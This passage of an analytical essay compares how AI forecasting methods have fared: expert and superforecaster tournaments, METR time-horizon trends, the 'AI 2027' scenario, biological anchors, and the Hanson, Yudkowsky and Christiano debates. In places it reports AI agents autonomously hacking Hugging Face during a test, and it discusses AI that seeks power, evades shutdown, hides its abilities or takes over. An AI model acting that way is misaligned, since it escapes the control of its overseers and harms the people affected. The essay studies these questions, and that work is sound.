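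Answers to the question about 15 percent growth suggest that better growth forecasts may not settle the risk debate. Concerned participants put the chance of such growth at 15 to 75 percent, and skeptics put it at 0.1 to 11.2 percent. But the 22 participants disagreed, even within their groups, about how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. Vincent, who was concerned, would raise the estimated chance of catastrophe to 60 percent because growth like that would require very powerful AI. Stella, also concerned, would lower it to 1 percent, because the question counted only production under human control and so implied that people had learned to control such AI.

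### Reference classes and long arguments

Much of the discussion was about how to reason. Skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Blake compared AI warnings with fears about overpopulation, Halley's Comet and the Y2K bug, all of which sounded reasonable to many people at the time. Several concerned participants replied that base rates are little use when AI could change the world so much.

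The concerned group also had a reference class, species that met a more intelligent one. Many large mammals, for example, died out on most continents after humans arrived. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 22.9 to 17.5 percent after finding that the record of *Homo sapiens* driving other human species extinct was less bleak than they had thought. This is the experiment's clearest case of a reference class changing someone's forecast, even though the concerned group supposedly distrusts reference classes.

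The extinction rate in the species comparison depends on whether one counts large mammals, other human species or every animal that has lived near people. Homo sapiens is also the newcomer in every case, so a long list of extinctions is closer to one example of superior intelligence than to many. Unlike the Y2K bug, though, the comparison does involve contests between unequal minds.

The groups also disagreed about how far to trust long arguments. Skeptics distrusted chains of untested theoretical steps and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. They also said that extinction would require many things to go wrong. Teshi, a concerned participant, noticed that the two sides were doing the same calculation from opposite ends. A skeptic lists the conditions for extinction and multiplies their probabilities, while a concerned participant does the same with the conditions for survival.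 If each list has four conditions, each with a 50 percent chance given the ones before it, the skeptic gets a 6 percent chance of extinction and the concerned participant gets 94 percent. Multiplying can't settle which list is right, because that depends on what happens if nobody does anything special, and therefore on how AI works.

These habits only partly match the distinction between outside and inside views. The skeptics' list of steps is an inside view because it comes from thinking through how a catastrophe would unfold, while a concerned participant who cites extinct mammals is taking an outside view.

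In one exchange, a dispute about precedent quickly became one about causes. Kim argued that books, trucks and computer chips had all helped people make more books, trucks and chips without causing explosive growth, so AI probably wouldn't cause it either. Kim added that AI companies could already hire many more clever people but didn't because of the cost. Xander answered that inventors had been the main limit on economic growth, and that AI researchers would be far cheaper than human ones and quicker to recruit. Dean pointed out that data centers take a long time to build. By then they were arguing about the costs of research, as Hanson and Yudkowsky had.

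### Whose change of mind would count

Each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds by 2030. The most informative question for the skeptics was whether the superforecasters' median forecast for AI extinction would reach 5 percent, and for the concerned group it was whether three of five prominent alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said the result wouldn't change their forecast at all. That question was also the most likely to increase disagreement between the groups, with an expected increase of about 10 percent for the median pair.

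Rosenberg and colleagues don't think participants were simply following their friends. When someone whose reasoning you trust changes their mind, there is probably new evidence that would convince you too, whereas someone whose reasoning you think is bad may have changed their mind for a bad reason.

That is plausible, but the two questions aren't equivalent. The superforecasters' median would have to rise about thirteenfold to reach 5 percent, which would be startling. The alignment researchers would only have to become less worried, and a skeptic already at 0.1 percent has little room to go lower in response. Nine of the skeptics were also superforecasters from the tournament, so they were partly being asked about themselves. A fairer test would have asked what skeptics would do if new evidence made respected alignment researchers much more alarmed.

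### How far the experiment separates method from belief

The researchers conclude that the groups have worldview differences that go beyond AI. They reason that if the groups disagreed only about facts, learning a new fact should change their minds. But participants learned few new facts from eight weeks of discussion, and three concerned participants did lower their forecasts when the political response was stronger than expected.

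People can still disagree after one piece of news for reasons other than method. Blake and Yael could accept a finding by METR and still disagree about whether AI would want to harm people or whether governments could stop it. To isolate method, researchers would need to ask everyone for the probability of each step in the same argument, then see whether people who agreed on the steps still disagreed about the conclusion.

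One skeptic estimated the risk of AI catastrophe in two ways. Their direct estimate was 0.2 percent. They also answered a series of questions into which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had broken the case for catastrophe, and those answers implied a risk about a hundred times lower. Although the end points weren't worded identically and the skeptic admitted to rounding up because 2100 is so far away, the same person's beliefs still produced very different numbers under the two methods. The skeptic settled on 0.1 percent, much nearer the direct estimate.

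The groups' make-up is another difficulty. The researchers chose people because they disagreed, and nearly all the skeptics were generalist forecasters, while all the concerned participants worked on AI or knew it well. Profession, social circle, method and opinion about AI therefore varied together, and eleven people in each group are too few to separate their effects. The researchers observed worldviews in forum posts and calls but didn't measure them. They suggest doing so in future work, for instance by checking whether the same people also distrust long theoretical arguments on other subjects.

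The conditional forecasts are also shaky. Participants spent only about ten minutes on most questions. When the concerned group had an hour for a question about two escalating AI disasters, their median forecast of catastrophe if those disasters occurred fell from 37 to 17 percent, so the disasters went from raising their forecast to lowering it. People may also not know what would change their minds. Concerned participants often said that particular policies wouldn't affect their forecasts much, but the news that did affect them was mostly political. And most questions could easily have ranked differently with a different eleven people in each group.

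### The 2030 questions in late 2026

One question was whether AI will be responsible for solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the remaining Hilbert problems or the Collatz conjecture. A panel would decide whether the key pieces of the solution came from prompting an AI system. The skeptics gave this a 20 percent chance, and the other group gave it 10 percent. Both groups forecast that it would barely affect their views on catastrophe, so even an enormous advance in AI ability could leave their disagreement unchanged.

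An incident in July 2026 is closer to what the skeptics said they wanted to see. About 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. METR (August 2026) examined the break-in in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The incident is relevant to the question of whether developers will try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power, because that question counts autonomous hacking as power-seeking. The median skeptic gave such an attempt a 5 percent chance and the median concerned participant 30 percent. The incident bears less directly on the question about METR and doesn't answer it, because that question requires a finding that models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown.

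Participants might still interpret such an incident differently. Blake told the moderators in 2023 that a limited warning could reduce the risk by raising the alarm. Blake would be only marginally more worried after real physical harm, and somewhat but not radically more worried if the harm continued or grew. Rosenberg and colleagues also leave open how much being right about 2030 should increase trust in a group's forecasts for 2100.

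## How each way of forecasting AI has performed so far

Enough shorter-range forecasts about AI have come due that we can compare methods, although nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100. The shorter-range forecasts include answers to tournament questions from 2022, trends that researchers extended into 2026, and detailed scenarios of the next few years. AI has mostly advanced faster than forecasters expected, while economic growth has stayed close to normal.

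### The 2022 tournament

The tournament in which superforecasters and specialists failed to persuade each other about long-term risks also included many questions about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. On four of them, AI did better than most participants expected. Three were about scores on the tests MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

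| Result that came true | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters were further off. If the four results had been independent, the chance of getting all of them would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' forecasts and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. But the same advances in language models contributed to all four, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

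Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both technologies, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Generally expecting rapid technological progress would not have produced a good record.

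Two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the typical participant. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but the medians did not beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to questions about rare events that didn't happen and quantities that change slowly. The result is therefore weak evidence about how to forecast AI, where assuming no change would have failed badly on the four results in the table.

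According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt found a similar outcome in an earlier series of forecasts, in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH between 2021 and 2023. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

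The results are evidence that knowing the field helped and that both groups gave too little weight to continued fast progress. They are weaker evidence against the outside view. Although superforecasters are known for starting from base rates, the scoring compares groups of people rather than methods, and a superforecaster who extended the trend in MATH scores was also using past data.

### Rival theories of AI progress

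Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects AI to improve more smoothly than Yudkowsky does, had also forecast the Olympiad result. Christiano gave a gold medal by 2025 a chance of less than 8 percent, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 percent. Yudkowsky was closer, so a neutral observer should at least double the odds of his view relative to Christiano's. The odds should not rise much more than that, because both thought gold was unlikely and they mainly disagreed about whether progress would be smooth or sudden. AI could have reached gold either way.

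In 2023 a LessWrong contributor reviewed the predictions from the foom debate that could already be checked, and judged that Hanson had done somewhat better than Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky was right that hand-coding a vast number of facts would not produce a capable AI, but Hanson was closer on the importance of computing power and on how easily AI projects would share improvements. The contributor concluded that forecasters shouldn't rely heavily on concepts that haven't yet produced good predictions.

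That supports Hanson's preference for tested economic ideas more than it supports his growth modes, which played no part in those predictions.

### Extrapolating METR's time horizons

The best-known trend in AI forecasting tracks METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the AI runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to do a set of software tasks and times them, then has each model attempt the same tasks several times. It fits a curve for how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

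*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. The best models at the time of the paper had a horizon of about an hour. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

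We can work out what someone in March 2025 would have predicted for 20 months later.

| Assumption in March 2025 | Predicted horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 hour |
| Doubling every seven months | 7 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 32 hours |
| Actual result | Up to 27 hours |

Extrapolating the long-run trend gave a figure about four times too low, which was much better than assuming no change. A forecaster who assumed that the apparent recent speed-up was real would have been close. As with economic growth, the forecast depended heavily on how many years of data the forecaster used.

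People who expected the trend to break have mostly done worse. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls finding some arguments for very fast progress in 2025 fairly compelling. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success on practice tasks, and this might have produced an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Progress had sped up, with the doubling time falling from a historical 210 days to about 135, but there was no very large jump.

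In February 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that the curve of AI progress was about to flatten. That same day, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that kept to the trend, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026).

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because the trend might have sped up, and put the middle 60 percent of her distribution between about 15 and 40 hours. The next month, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) abandoned her forecast as much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

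METR's November figure of 27 hours was close to Cotra's first median forecast and far below her revised one. She seems to have overreacted to one data point, METR's February estimate, which was very uncertain, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 66 hours. But her revision may have been less wrong than it appears, because METR changed its tasks between February and November, and she had doubted that anyone could build a test hard enough to measure the true figure.

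The time-horizon measure has weaknesses. METR warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its older set of tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a steady doubling time does not necessarily mean steady progress.

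ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a consistent timing error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, turning a 27-hour horizon into 12 or 62 hours. The trend's slope is therefore more trustworthy than its level. Uncertainty about the level makes it harder to predict when AI will reach a particular ability, because the date depends on both.

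### "AI 2027" and its revisions

A detailed scenario is harder to score than a trend because it contains dozens of claims. It can get the order of events right and the dates wrong, or the technology right and the politics wrong. The *AI 2027* team has graded its own scenario and regularly published new forecasts, which makes it easier to hold to account than most forecasters, although outsiders might grade the scenario differently.

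The AI Futures Project forecasters' own estimates were often later than the dates in their scenario, and they have moved a lot. One milestone they forecast is an automated coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In August 2026 the group judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

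By then they had also identified some errors. In the scenario, China consolidates its AI projects in mid-2026, but they had seen no sign of that. They had also overestimated public attention to AI, judging by one survey, and the quality of security at leading companies. The section on early 2026, about the automation of programming, had held up well. Like Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, the scenario was more accurate about technology than about society.

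In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusual access to the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace by about 1.7, which matches 2 to the power of 0.8. That put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

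Less than three months earlier, the group's forecasting model had given this less than a 4 percent chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group. On this measure, the original story came closer than the more elaborate model the group built later. Lifland and colleagues now all expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will automate all white-collar work before 2028.

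They may have updated too much in response to one report. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3, and at 1.3 the same calculation gives only about 1.2 for AI's share. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

Much of the November forecast by Kokotajlo and his co-authors extrapolates trends, although they have a reputation for inside-view reasoning. They extended trends in the research judgement of AI systems, the speed-up that staff reported, and the share of tasks that Anthropic had automated. These simple methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They then used their causal model to estimate how automation would speed up further progress, and it gave a median of February 2027.

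### Capability and the economy

The economy has changed much less than AI has. The World Bank's projection of 2.5 percent world growth in 2026 would have looked ordinary at any time in the past few decades. Around the middle of that year, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 459* that American unemployment was low and growth was decent, which he found impossible to reconcile with what he and others who work on AI were seeing.

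He was discussing *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, a 2026 paper by economists including Anton Korinek. They estimate that the American AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025. That is less than 1 percent of the roughly $30 trillion economy, so the sector could double without changing total growth much. Spending on computing rose from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025, an increase equal to about 0.4 percent of GDP. Any imported equipment in that figure adds nothing to American output.

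Falling prices hide more of the growth from anyone who looks only at revenue. Korinek and his co-authors calculate that AI output, adjusted for quality, grew almost 24-fold (2,271 percent) in 2025. If the price of each unit fell by 95 percent over the same period, revenue would grow by only about 20 percent.

The adjusted figure could easily mislead in the other direction, because it measures how much AI of a given ability people can buy, not how much they benefit from it. A company that gets 24 times as much AI for its money may use the extra on things of little value, such as longer reports. The calculation is a good reason not to treat GDP as a measure of AI's abilities, but it doesn't show that a hidden boom is already making people richer.

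Tests on real work also produce lower numbers than the benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The estimated length of tasks that AI can complete with an 80 percent success rate was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The lengths in *AI 2027* were 111 and 114 times those figures. The scenario was thus too slow on METR's estimate of the research speed-up but far too fast on Naam's measure of task length.

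Models' poor judgement seems to be one reason for the gap. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for employees.

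People who expected AI's abilities to improve rapidly can therefore cite the Olympiad and the time horizons, and people who expected slow economic effects can cite GDP. Both can claim to have been right, since the slow-diffusion argument always allowed for fast invention followed by gradual adoption. The forecasts that clearly did badly were that AI's abilities would stall and that AI would have transformed the whole economy by now.

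A result is more useful when the two sides expected different answers. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks this is partly true of METR's findings at Anthropic. Some economists had argued that extra AI labour would hardly speed up research, because researchers would still have to wait for computing power to run experiments. If AI has already helped to double the pace of research, the strong version of that view is wrong. Davidson adds that computing power could still become the bottleneck later, a version of the argument he always found more plausible, so he doesn't think an intelligence explosion is inevitable.

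### The June 2026 timeline survey

Forecasters have begun to adjust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports an April and May survey that defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

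Superforecasters had been more doubtful than the experts about AI progress on benchmarks in 2022, but they now expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did. Their average rating of AI's importance in 2040 had also risen more over the previous nine months. On a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology like electricity and 9 is one like agriculture, it rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Most individuals' ratings moved by less than one point in either direction.

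The panel still seems to have underestimated near-term progress. Panelists predicted the length of the longest task that AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Both medians were close to the 3.4 hours or so implied by the old trend of doubling every seven months, even though faster growth had been visible for more than a year.

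The published results cover when AI will arrive and how much it will matter, but not extinction. We therefore can't tell from them whether superforecasters have raised the 0.38 percent chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 that they gave in 2022. A superforecaster could come to expect AGI decades sooner without changing their extinction estimate, for example because they think people would keep control of AGI.

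### Short-run accuracy and forecasts of extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether the more accurate participants in the 2022 tournament were more or less worried about catastrophe. The correlations were close to zero for all the long-term risks, and none was statistically significant. This was a fairly weak test, because only some of the 38 questions were about AI and many were about events that hardly anyone expected. It could have missed a modest link between accuracy about AI and views on AI risk. Still, the tournament doesn't support claims that the best forecasters favor either side of the debate.

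Good short-run forecasts can support part of an argument about extinction. Suppose you give a 10 percent chance to a theory on which AI progresses very fast and the risk of extinction is 20 percent, and a 90 percent chance to one on which progress is slow and the risk is 0.1 percent. Your overall estimate of the risk is about 2.1 percent. Now suppose the benchmark results were two and a half times as likely on the fast-progress theory, which is roughly the ratio between the experts' and superforecasters' average probabilities. Your confidence in that theory should rise to about 22 percent, and your estimate of the risk to 4.4 percent.

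The rise depends entirely on linking fast progress to high risk. Someone who expects fast progress and good control of AI would see no cause for alarm in the same benchmark results. A correct forecast of Olympiad gold is evidence about how quickly AI improves, but it provides hardly any evidence about what goals a very capable AI would have or whether people could stop it.

Waiting will not settle the matter quickly either. If one person gives extinction by 2030 a 10 percent chance and another gives it 0.1 percent, survival until then is only about 1.1 times as likely on the second view. Survival would therefore be weak evidence against the first estimate, even though that estimate could be a hundred times too high.

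## Where method and conclusion come apart

Method doesn't fully explain the disagreement about AI risk. Several of the best-known participants disagree with others who use the same method, or agree with others who use a different one.

### Growth forecasts that cross the divide

Hanson and the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed mostly reason from economic history. Hanson looks at past jumps between economic eras and expects output to double within weeks or months after the next transition. The economists look at technologies that spread within one era and expect growth of a few percent a year, even if AI progress is rapid. The survey's variance decomposition showed that economists also disagree among themselves, mostly about how the economy would respond to a given level of AI.

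Yudkowsky rejects both kinds of comparison, yet his growth forecast is much closer to the economists' than to Hanson's. He expects ordinary growth until AI abruptly ends the world, for reasons that resemble the argument from slow adoption. In 2021, he said, researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the time went to bureaucracy. In his view, the laws that already stop people from building houses would also hold back an AI that could build them, but regulation wouldn't stop an AI that could kill everyone. He and the economists can therefore agree that institutions adopt technology slowly and still disagree about whether slow adoption protects people from AI.

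People can also agree on when AGI will arrive and disagree about what happens next. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that some people think AGI would only keep ordinary progress going, so even if it arrived in 2030, they would expect about as much change by 2050 as between 2000 and 2025. She saw a good chance that the world of 2050 would be as different from today's as today's is from the world of hunter-gatherers.

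### Christiano's smooth trends and high risk

Christiano extrapolates trends, as many skeptics do, and Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side. But he has put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, and the chance that most humans die because of one at 11 percent. Those figures put him with the concerned group in the eight-week experiment, although the questions weren't identical.

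In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", Paul Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. That means four years of growth averaging about 19 percent a year before any year of 100 percent growth. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, and that one would already be useful enough to transform the economy.

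Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this online in September 2021. Yudkowsky's favourite recent example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which he said broke the trend in playing strength even though it contained little that was new. Christiano answered that such jumps happen when a large lab takes over a problem from individual programmers. He expected companies to spend trillions on AI before it became dangerous, so they would have found the easy improvements by then. In a follow-up discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano still thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of AlphaGo's jump.

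Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what to infer from chimpanzees. Human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, but only humans have built nuclear plants. Yudkowsky concluded that a small change in design can produce an enormous range of abilities. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it left easy improvements unused, whereas AI companies will constantly be looking for usefulness. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that forgot to set up a sales department and sold almost nothing until it did. Christiano's argument is a good reason to expect fewer jumps from companies than from evolution. It is less reassuring if companies don't know which changes produce general ability, because they could then stumble on one as evolution did.

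Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on the order of events in AI self-improvement but disagreed about how much time would separate them. Christiano thought that if one system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, a system built years earlier could have done it in a month. Yudkowsky thought the mediocre self-improver might come only a month, or an hour, before the great one.

Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky kept to one method. Christiano cited chess engines, ships and world output, and Yudkowsky cited nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers and Bitcoin. Yudkowsky had said for years that he would rather not argue by analogy, but he often returned to the chimpanzee example. Trends did not make Christiano certain, since he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

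Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find anything to bet on. Christiano expected Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to earn less than $10 million a year at first and then roughly double its income annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. He expected fairly ordinary growth until the end, so years of ordinary growth could hardly count against him. They eventually settled on the Olympiad question, where their probabilities were not far apart. Yudkowsky did treat some results as tests. In later exchanges, he offered one result as slight evidence for Christiano, then said another, a program reported to have learned Atari games from very little play, would falsify Christiano's view if true.

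Even if Christiano is right that progress will be smooth, people could lose control of AI. Gradual progress gives people time to test weaker systems, but they must also learn how to make AI safe and be willing to slow down when a test goes badly. One reader of the exchange thought smooth progress could be the more frightening scenario, because changing conditions would keep disrupting people's plans, and fairly crude systems might kill everyone before superintelligence arrived.

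### Biological anchors

In 2020 Cotra wrote a long report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy on when AI might transform the world. Her model has four steps.

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI. Cotra made several guesses from biology, called anchors, and weighted them. One anchor was the computing done by a human brain, and another was the computing done by all animal brains over the course of evolution.
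2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms reduce that amount.
3. Project how cheap computing will become and how much companies will spend on it.
4. Find the date when they can afford enough.

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

People disagree about whether Cotra's model is an inside or outside view. Epoch AI contrasts it with Davidson's priors and presents it as reasoning from the inner workings of AI, which would make it an inside view. Kokotajlo put it on both his inside-view and outside-view lists in *Taboo "Outside View"*. The model extends trends in prices and spending, which looks like an outside view, but Cotra needed a theory of how AI resembles a brain to choose the anchors.

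Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected using estimates of the brain's computing power to forecast AI. His fictional character Humbali defends the outside view, arguing that such an estimate is a base rate, so a humble forecaster must stay close to it. Yudkowsky answered that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would use 20 watts as a base rate for the power an AI needs, because chips and brains use energy too differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently. The amount of computation needed also depends on how much researchers know about building AI, which nobody can put on a graph.

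Six years later, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged that Cotra had been right about the importance of computing power but that her forecast was about twenty years too late. She had assumed that better algorithms made computing about 1.3 times as effective each year, and the real figure was about 3. Because of this and some smaller errors, she had effective computing power growing 3.6-fold a year when it actually grew 10.7-fold. A trillion-fold increase from 2020 would take about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one. When a reviewer kept the method of Davidson's 2023 version of the model but put in measured growth rates, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

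Yudkowsky expected a new approach to AI to overturn the calculations. Astral Codex Ten notes that none has, but that he was right to expect AGI sooner than the 2050s. His comparison with watts now looks too strong, since AI has improved fairly predictably with computing power. But we can't infer from this whether the human brain is a good guide to how much computing power AGI needs.

### What still divides Hanson and Yudkowsky

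Even if Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on a method and on how fast AI will improve, they would still disagree about whether the gains stay within one project. Hanson expects rivals to copy, buy or rediscover most improvements. Yudkowsky expects the decisive system to be a research prototype that is far ahead of anything on the market and may hide what it can do. In 2021 he cited AlphaGo and the language model GPT-3 when he said the previous few years had gone even further in the direction he had argued for than he had predicted. Those systems are good evidence that general methods can beat hand-built ones, which he and Hanson had also argued about, but weaker evidence that one project can keep its lead.

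Hanson and Yudkowsky would also disagree about whether a world run by AIs with different values is a catastrophe. Hanson thinks of AIs as humanity's descendants, products of our culture much as children are. Our biological descendants' values would drift too, and our ancestors would have found many of ours appalling. He therefore doesn't consider a peaceful handover to AIs with unfamiliar values a disaster in itself, though he would consider a violent takeover one. Yudkowsky expects AIs to kill everyone and turn the world into something as worthless as paperclips, and he doesn't regard such machines as our descendants.

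This is partly a question of fact, because an AI trained on human culture might keep many human values or hardly any, and partly a question of what matters. Suppose two people both see a 60 percent chance that AIs will eventually replace humans, including a 1 percent chance that they do so violently. One person counts any replacement as a catastrophe and reports a 60 percent risk, while the other counts only violent replacement and reports 1 percent. Their survey answers about risk would be very different even though they expect the same events.

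### Arguments on the Lex Fridman podcast

In the September 2026 revision of *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. They then compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk, each with one optimistic and one pessimistic argument, and classified the conclusions as contradictory in 82 percent of the pairs.

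For those pairs, the models identified the claims on which the two arguments clashed and the root disagreements among them, those that would remain if the others were settled. Koçak and colleagues compared how often each type of claim appeared among the root disagreements and among the arguments' premises, to see which types caused more than their share of conflict.

| Type of claim | Existential risk: share of root disagreements | Existential risk: share of premises | Jobs: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of premises |
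|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes (what leads to what) | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
| Facts | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

The remaining disagreements were about definitions. So guests who disagreed about extinction mostly disagreed about how AI works and what it will do, and less often about present facts or what is good. Hanson's dispute with Yudkowsky over descendants seems to be a fairly unusual kind.

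Guests also disagreed about different questions in the two debates. On jobs, they mainly disagreed about whether history is still a guide. Optimists said that new work had always replaced old, while pessimists said that machines able to think would break the pattern. This is very close to the dispute between the outside and inside views. On existential risk, guests disagreed about whether AI is a product whose behaviour its makers can foresee and control, or a process that develops in ways they can't foresee. The contrast suggests that method matters more in the debate about jobs than in the one about extinction.

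However, the study has no category for method, so disputes about method end up under other headings. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued on the podcast that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, argued that an existential risk allows no second chance. The models classified this disagreement as factual, although it is about whether a reference class applies. LeCun and Yampolskiy also disagreed about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four of their other disagreements followed from that one.

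Within each topic, optimists and pessimists used a similar mix of premise types. This is some evidence against the idea that the two sides reason in fundamentally different ways, but speakers who both cite facts can choose them by very different rules. The models also supplied at least one unstated premise for 76 percent of the conclusions. Two people checked the extracted arguments of thirty speakers, but the results still depend on how the models interpreted the guests.

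Koçak and colleagues point out that the eight-week experiment also found that the dispute came more from beliefs about causes and forecasts than from morals. The agreement is reassuring because the two studies used such different methods, one having a few people talk for weeks and the other using recordings of people who mostly never met.

### Field's survey, and three rival explanations

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and can always be switched off, while others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that will come to want its own survival. Neither view requires a particular forecasting method.

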